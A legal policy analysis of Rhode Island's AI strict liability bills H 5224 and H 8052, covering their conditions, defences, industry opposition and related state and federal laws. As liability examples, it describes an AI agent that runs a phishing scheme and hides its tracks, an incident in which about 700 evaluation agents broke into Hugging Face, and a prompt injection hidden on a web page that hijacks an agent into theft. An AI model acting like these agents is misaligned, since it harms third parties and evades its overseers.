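In June 2025, New York Assembly Member Alex Bores introduced a similar strict liability bill, *Assembly Bill A8833*. It defines a covered model by its initial training alone, which avoids the conflict between two fine-tuning thresholds.

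### What an injured person had to prove

A plaintiff who sued under H 5224 would have had to establish four things:

- The plaintiff was not a user of the model and suffered an injury of a kind that counts in an ordinary negligence claim.
- The model's conduct caused the injury, and the connection was close enough for the law to recognise.
- An adult human of sound mind who did the same would have committed negligence, an intentional tort or a crime. (A tort is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract, and intentional torts include fraud and trespass.)
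- Neither the user nor any intermediary that had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it.

Weil defended the limit to non-users on economic grounds. Users who suffer harm can demand compensation or switch to a competitor, which gives companies some reason to protect them, but non-users have no such leverage. The bill defined neither "user" nor "non-user", so some people's status is unclear. A patient whose doctor consults a model is probably a non-user, while a passenger who gives instructions to a self-driving car could be either.

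The comparison with a human makes the bill narrower than the label "strict liability" suggests. Kevin Frazier, who opposed state AI liability laws, fairly described it in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* as applying "a standard similar to strict liability". The developer's own care was irrelevant, but the model had to do something wrongful. Similarly, when an employee injures someone at work, the employer pays even if it hired and supervised the employee carefully, but usually only if the employee was at fault.

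This comparison also weakens one of Weil's arguments for strict liability. In his 2024 article he wrote that strict liability is easier for courts to apply than negligence because they need not decide what reasonable care requires in a highly technical field. Under H 5224 a jury would still have had to decide whether conduct was reasonable, but it would have judged what the model did, not how engineers trained it. That is usually easier, because jurors know more about conduct such as careless driving than about training methods.

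Under the fourth condition, H 5224 would have given an injured person a claim against the developer only if everyone between them was innocent. The plaintiff would have had to prove that innocence, even for companies whose records the plaintiff had never seen. In Filan's interview, Weil said that under his preferred rules an injured person might instead sue every company that had built, adapted or deployed the model.

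### Mental states, defences and defamation

Many torts depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended. Fraud, for example, requires a false statement that the speaker knows to be false or makes recklessly. The bill barred developers from avoiding liability by arguing that AI systems are incapable of having mental states. Instead, it created a rebuttable presumption. If a person who behaved as the system did would have had the relevant mental state, the court would presume that the system had it too. The developer could try to disprove this in the particular case, perhaps with logs showing that the system had relied on false information.

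The presumption refers only to torts, although the test of wrongful conduct also includes crimes. This would rarely matter, because most crimes that injure someone are also torts.

The bill gave the developer two affirmative defences, which the developer would have to prove. One was that the model met the standard of care for humans who perform the same function. This mostly repeats the question of negligence, which the plaintiff has already had to prove. A jury that has found the model's conduct negligent by human standards cannot easily find that it met those standards. Asking the question twice, with the burden of proof on a different side each time, could confuse jurors.

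The defence does add protection for torts that a careful person can commit. For example, an AI agent managing a warehouse might sell goods that a thief had stored there, without anyone at the warehouse knowing they were stolen. A human manager who did this could be liable to the true owner for conversion, the tort of taking control of someone else's property, for which an honest mistake is generally no excuse. The defence would probably protect the AI's developer, because the agent was as careful as a good manager.

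The other defence covered capabilities failures, in which the system performs worse than its user expected but does nothing that would be wrongful if a person did it. Suppose a hospital buys a model that usually finds tumours too faint for doctors to see, and it misses one. If a competent radiologist would have missed it too, the developer would owe nothing under the bill. But the plaintiff would have lost even without this defence, because a radiologist who missed the tumour would not have been negligent. The clause seems mainly to reassure developers that the bill did not require superhuman performance.

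The bill did not cover defamation claims. Its text does not say why, but the most likely reason is that the First Amendment restricts liability without fault for false statements. Chatbots invent damaging claims about real people often enough to have led to many lawsuits, but a person whom a model falsely called a criminal would have had to rely on existing law.

### An agent that turns to phishing

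Weil gives an example of how he intended the bill to work. A user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides the easiest way is to send phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords or personal details, and steal the recipients' identities. It covers its tracks so well that a reasonably careful user would not prevent or discover the fraud.

Under existing law, the victims would have to show that the developer omitted a specific precaution that would have stopped the agent, which may be impossible. Under the bill, they could base their claim on the agent's conduct, because they are not users and a person who sent those emails would be committing fraud. The court would presume that the agent intended to deceive, because a human who acted that way would have. Neither defence would help the developer, since an honest business manager would not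 steal identities. If the agent ran on a covered model, the developer would be liable. It might still dispute some of the losses, since courts are often cautious about negligence claims for purely financial harm.

The result changes if the user could have anticipated the fraud. Suppose news reports had described similar agents stealing identities, and the user checked the agent's work every day but missed the emails. The developer could argue that the user could reasonably have anticipated the conduct, which would defeat strict liability. The user, however, may have taken reasonable care and so not be negligent either. Weil's testimony assumed that a user who could have anticipated the harm would probably be liable under current law, but negligence also requires a failure to take reasonable care. The victims could again have nobody to sue successfully, and this problem would grow as a type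 of misconduct became better known.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents joined the attack.

If H 5224 had been law and had applied to the incident, Hugging Face would have met several of its conditions. Hugging Face was not using the agents, and a person who broke into its systems without permission would have committed a crime. It would still have had to show that the agents ran on covered models and that it suffered a recognised injury. But OpenAI was the developer and, since it ran the evaluation, apparently also the user. The bill imposed strict liability only if the user could not reasonably have anticipated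 the conduct. Read literally, it would have excused OpenAI from strict liability if OpenAI could reasonably have anticipated the attack.

A company facing a negligence claim normally argues that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Under the bill, OpenAI would have had a reason to argue that the harm was foreseeable. California sued the company in November. According to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), the state's central allegation is that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Proving that would help a negligence claim but could defeat a claim under the bill's strict liability rule.

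Hugging Face could have made both claims and let the court decide which one fitted the facts. But if the attack was foreseeable, Hugging Face would have had to prove that OpenAI had omitted a reasonable precaution, which was the burden the bill was supposed to remove. A judge might have avoided this by reading "user" to mean someone other than the developer, since the condition was meant to keep developers from being liable for other people's misuse. The drafters could have settled the matter by writing that meaning into the bill.

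## Opposition, the 2026 rewrite and the bill's two defeats

The House Judiciary Committee took up H 5224 on 11 February 2025, and business groups sent letters opposing it the same day. In June, two legal scholars argued over whether states should make AI developers liable at all.

### The objections of 2025

The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2025), an alliance of trade groups, argued that the original developer of a model has "little to no visibility or control" over how other businesses use it, and that the business that builds the model into a product is often better placed to understand the risks and monitor the results. The coalition wanted each company to be responsible only for the steps it controls.

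H 5224 went some way towards this. The developer was strictly liable only if neither the user nor any company that had modified the model could reasonably have anticipated the conduct. If the business closest to the customer could not have foreseen the harm, its better knowledge of the customer would not have prevented that harm. The developer can still redesign the model or test it more before release, as Weil pointed out. The coalition's argument is stronger when a modification has unexpected effects. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model lightly on its sales records, and the model starts to defraud strangers. The original developer would have to pay for harm caused by a change it neither made nor saw.

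The coalition also quoted Newsom's veto of California's SB 1047, in which he faulted that bill for ignoring "whether an AI system is deployed in high-risk environments". That criticism fits H 5224 poorly because the Rhode Island bill would have imposed no duties in advance and applied only after a model had hurt someone.

TechNet (2025), a technology trade group that also signed the coalition's letter, warned that the bill would "completely foreclose" the open release of large models because developers could not account for misuse. But the bill did not make developers strictly liable for deliberate misuse by users, such as a criminal who downloads a model and uses it for fraud. Accidents are a bigger problem for open release because a company that has published its model cannot monitor copies on other people's computers or withdraw faulty ones, as it could if the model ran only on its own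 servers.

TechNet also complained that the bill did not define "user". This could have mattered if an outsider hijacked an AI agent, for example by hiding instructions on a web page the agent read, and made it steal a stranger's money. The attacker would have intended the theft but would arguably have been neither a user nor someone who modified the model. The developer could therefore have been strictly liable for the theft, unless a court decided that the attack broke the chain of causation.

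TechNet's last main objection was that the $100 million threshold was arbitrary and would soon be outdated. The bill also required more than 10^26 training operations, and very few models had passed that mark. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first was xAI's Grok-3, which came out later in the month of the hearing. Epoch AI's list of estimates to mid-2025 included only one other model above the mark, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and Epoch AI called that figure speculative. The largest openly downloadable model on the list, Meta's Llama 3.1, was trained with less than 40% of that number of operations.

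There appears to be no published count for late 2026, but Epoch AI projected in 2025 that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 (plausibly as few as 10 or as many as 80), and more than 200 by 2030. The cost test would have excluded some of these as computing became cheaper, but Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* shows that the most advanced models already cost hundreds of millions of dollars by 2025. TechNet was therefore probably right that the thresholds would become outdated, since they would have covered more and more models that were no longer at the frontier. A clause for updating the thresholds, like California's, would have dealt with this.

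### Frazier and Weil

In AI Frontiers on 4 June 2025, Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, argued more broadly against state liability laws. He said judges without technical expertise could shape AI development in unintended ways while norms for the technology were still forming. He also argued that dozens of state laws would force companies to hire more lawyers, which large laboratories could afford more easily than small firms. He wanted Congress to prevent "fifty different regulatory regimes".

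Weil replied eight days later that governments' lack of expertise was a reason to prefer liability. A regulator has to choose the right precautions in advance, even though experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. Under strict liability, the company chooses them and pays damages if they fail. Courts would have had to judge the conduct of models and their users, but not design a safety programme.

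Weil also argued that strict liability avoids a patchwork of state rules because it gives companies no procedures to comply with. It does avoid conflicting safety procedures, but states could still differ on who can sue, which models count and what defences apply, as Rhode Island's two versions do. Frazier's point about small firms hardly applied to H 5224, since a company that can spend $100 million training one model is not small.

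The House of Representatives had just passed a ten-year moratorium on many state AI rules. Weil thought the moratorium would leave a vacuum, because Congress was unlikely to replace the state laws. He accepted that there was a case for a single federal liability rule. Congress later dropped the moratorium.

Some people who want more regulation also criticize liability. Ramakrishnan (2026) argued in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that liability after the fact is inadequate on its own and "in certain respects perverse" while society relies heavily on developers to find their own models' risks. Under negligence law, a company that investigates a danger may create evidence that it knew of the danger. Strict liability reduces this problem because the company pays whether or not it knew. Ramakrishnan wanted government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' work before anything went wrong.

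Both Rhode Island bills had stalled by the time of this debate. The House committee held H 5224 for further study on 11 February, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 5224* (2025). S 358 had nine sponsors, all Democrats, but it went to the Senate Judiciary Committee instead of the new AI committee that Gu chaired. The Judiciary Committee held it on 18 March, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025). Neither chamber voted on its bill. TechNet had asked the House committee for this outcome, but committees hold so many bills that this is weak evidence that its letter persuaded anyone.

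### The rewritten bill

Carson tried again on 27 February 2026 with H 8052, which had three co-sponsors and no Senate companion. It kept the basic idea but changed most of the terms:

| Subject | H 5224 (2025) | H 8052 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million, and their derivatives | Any AI system |
| Developer | Whoever does training above the thresholds | Whoever first trains or fine-tunes a model, at any scale |
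| Who can sue | Non-users | Anyone, including users |
| Injury | Must count as harm in an ordinary negligence claim | "All injuries" |
| The system's conduct | Would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime by a human | Same |
| Users and intermediaries | Did not intend the conduct and could not reasonably have anticipated it | Did not intend the conduct or cause it by negligence |
| Mental state | Rebuttable presumption | Same, with separate instructions for trials with and without a jury |
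| System met the human standard of care | Affirmative defence to strict liability | Absolute defence to all liability, including under common law and existing statutes |
| Capabilities failure | Affirmative defence to strict liability | Absolute defence to all liability, as above |
| Defamation | No new liability | No new liability |

Dropping the thresholds would have helped people harmed by smaller systems, probably including the self-driving cars Carson used as her example in 2025. It would also have created many more potential defendants. The bill's definition of an AI system could cover a spam filter or a credit-scoring tool. A small company that adapted a free model would have become a developer, so Frazier's concern about small firms applied fully to this version.

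A company that fine-tuned someone else's model could have been both a developer and an intermediary. If the company had been careful and the model still injured someone, the company and the original developer might both have been liable. The bill had no rule for dividing the cost between them.

H 8052 would have let users sue. Frazier's essay began with the lawsuit of Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after forming an intense emotional bond with a Character.AI chatbot. H 5224 would not have helped a Rhode Island family in the same position, because the boy was a user. Under H 8052, the family could have argued that a person who behaved as the chatbot did would have been negligent.

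The new condition on users and intermediaries fixed the flaw in the 2025 bill that could have left the phishing victims with nobody to sue. Under H 8052, the victims could sue the user for negligence if the user had been careless, and the developer would pay if the user had been careful. OpenAI could no longer have avoided strict liability for the Hugging Face intrusion by arguing that the attack was foreseeable. As the agents' user, it would have had to argue that its own negligence caused the attack, which would have made it liable anyway.

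Under this condition, a developer would have escaped strict liability if a user's carelessness had contributed to the harm, even if the user couldn't afford to pay damages. Careless users who were themselves injured would also have had no strict liability claim. Rhode Island courts normally reduce a careless plaintiff's damages instead of rejecting the claim.

### Defences against existing claims

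The change to the defences was more serious. In H 5224, the defences applied only to the new strict liability claim, so an injured person who lost on that claim could still sue for negligence or over a defective product. In H 8052, they would have defeated those claims as well.

Suppose a self-driving car hits a pedestrian on a dark road where no human driver could have seen her. The car's sensors detected her, but the car didn't brake because the manufacturer had neglected a routine software fix. Under existing law, she would have a reasonable claim that the manufacturer was negligent or the design was defective. Under H 8052, the manufacturer could answer that the car had driven as well as a careful human, and she would recover nothing.

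The defence for capabilities failures could also have protected companies that broke their promises. Suppose the company that sold the hospital its tumour-finding model had promised that it would outperform a radiologist, knowing that a recent update had damaged the model. If a radiologist would also have missed the tumour, the bill, read literally, would have protected the company from the patient's negligence claim and perhaps from the hospital's claim for breach of warranty.

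These defences could have left some developers better off than they would have been without the bill. Once a system reliably performed as well as a careful person, its developer would have faced little liability, even if the developer could easily have made the system safer. That conflicts with Weil's aim of encouraging precautions beyond standard practice.

The bill also applied both defences to a "covered model or covered model derivative", terms it no longer defined. A court would probably have treated the phrase as a leftover and given the defences to every developer, but it might have decided that no system qualified, which would have left developers with no statutory defence. The same undefined terms appeared in the definition of fine-tuning, which is part of how the bill defined a developer.

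### The 2026 testimony

The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) largely repeated its letter from the year before. It still described the bill as covering "certain" AI models and harm to non-users, although H 8052 had dropped both limits. The letter therefore did not mention the changes that mattered most to local businesses, some of which might have become developers by fine-tuning a model.

In its *Memorandum in Opposition to Rhode Island HB 8052* (2026), the debt buyer PRA Group agreed that AI developers should be accountable, but objected that the bill could reach companies outside the technology industry. PRA wanted a law tailored to "high-risk applications, such as frontier models", which was close to what Carson had proposed in 2025. It also suggested limiting AI laws to systems that make material decisions about matters such as consumers' finances, health or employment. That test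 might include software that decides how to pursue a debt.

TechNet (2026) opposed the bill in more detail than before. It argued that strict liability removes the incentive to invest in safety because a careful company is liable too. This overlooks the money a company saves by preventing accidents. TechNet also warned that tracing an injury to a particular development decision is exceptionally difficult, but H 8052 required a plaintiff to trace the injury only to what the system did. Under negligence, which TechNet preferred, the plaintiff usually has to identify the developer's mistake as well.

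TechNet objected to the presumption about mental states, arguing that AI systems have no intent and only generate outputs from statistical patterns. But the presumption does not depend on AI systems having intent. TechNet's better argument was that there is often no obvious human profession to supply a standard of care for general-purpose models. It also called the defences too narrow and asked for new ones based on reasonable care and recognised safety frameworks. A reasonable-care defence would have turned the bill back into a negligence law, with the burden of proof on the developer.

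A Providence resident active in a privacy group wrote in support of the bill. He compared AI systems to employees and argued that companies, which can be liable for their employees' wrongdoing at work, should not escape that responsibility by replacing people with software. The comparison suits the bill well, but he was wrong to say that victims cannot sue AI vendors at all. They can sue, although they may struggle to prove negligence or a defect.

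The committee held H 8052 for further study on 26 March 2026, according to BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026). TechNet's letter is dated 1 April, so it cannot have influenced that decision. The bill died at the end of the session without a floor vote.

### The AI laws that passed in 2026

McKee signed three AI laws that June, all on specific uses of the technology:

- **Companion chatbots.** Operators must have protocols for users who express thoughts of suicide, self-harm or violence, and must refer them to a crisis service. The chatbot must state that it is not human at the start of a session and at least every three hours. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.
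- **AI in therapy.** Licensed professionals may use AI for administrative and supporting tasks, but not to make therapeutic decisions. Companies may not offer AI as a substitute for a licensed therapist.
- **AI transcription.** Healthcare providers must tell patients when AI documents a visit, and must check the notes for accuracy.

The therapy and transcription laws took effect on 22 June, according to Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026). Chatbot operators must send annual reports to the attorney general from July 2027.

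These laws set requirements for a known group of businesses, whereas H 8052 would have exposed almost any AI developer to open-ended claims. The chatbot law also responded to particular deaths. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Legislation enacted to provide safety guidelines for AI chatbots* (2026) cites parents who told Congress that chatbots had failed to direct their suicidal children to help. Senate leaders had made the chatbot bill a priority, Castro reported, while H 8052 had no Senate sponsor.

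The chatbot law could still help some plaintiffs. Rhode Island courts generally treat the breach of a safety statute as evidence of negligence, so a family could argue that the company should have had the crisis protocol the law requires. The law would not help victims of an AI agent that causes harm in a way legislators have not anticipated.

### Liability outside Rhode Island

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published its model bill on catastrophic harm in July 2026 for any state to adopt. The bill covers harm that reaches a threshold, such as 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or more than $1 billion of property damage within a year. It applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations in a training run and control a model capable of causing such harm.

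The model bill covers a narrower range of harm than Rhode Island's bills but is stricter once that harm occurs. Victims do not have to show that the model did something wrongful by human standards, or that its user was innocent. A developer could be liable if terrorists used its model to make a biological weapon. A company that releases a model openly remains liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes. Victims also keep all their existing claims, which H 8052 would have restricted.

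The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that one failure could cause more damage than any "victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb". The developer might not be able to absorb it either, but the model bill, like H 5224, leaves out Weil's compulsory insurance and special punitive damages.

The institute's second model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), deals with smaller harms. It would treat frontier models as products even when companies provide them as a service. A developer that blames someone else's modification would have to prove that the modification caused the harm. H 5224 had required victims to show that any companies between them and the developer were not at fault.

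Other states have moved in both directions. A California law in force since January 2026 bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously but does not create strict liability, according to the legal information site Humanoid Liability. In Illinois, OpenAI backed SB 3444, which would protect developers from liability for catastrophes if they had published safety and transparency reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly (Tech Newsday, *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*, 2026). Like the institute's model bill, SB 3444 includes 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in its definition of catastrophe, so it would limit liability for much the same events for which the model bill would expand it.

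Most state bills on frontier AI leave out liability. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that leading proposals had dropped liability provisions and turned to transparency after the controversy over SB 1047. By 2026, several states were converging on requirements to publish safety frameworks, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

President Trump also ordered a crackdown on state AI regulation in December 2025, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law, as Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) pointed out. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that six months later, states were increasingly regulating AI anyway.

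The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act in Congress would have overridden state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. A liability bill like Rhode Island's would probably have fallen outside those three subjects, and *Congress moves at tech pace* also describes an exception for general law. The revised version would not override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

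A separate Senate proposal, the AI LEAD Act, would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability rules. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the act would supersede state law only where the two conflict. A state could probably keep a strict liability rule like H 5224's, but the federal act might supersede the absolute defences in H 8052 if they blocked claims it allowed.
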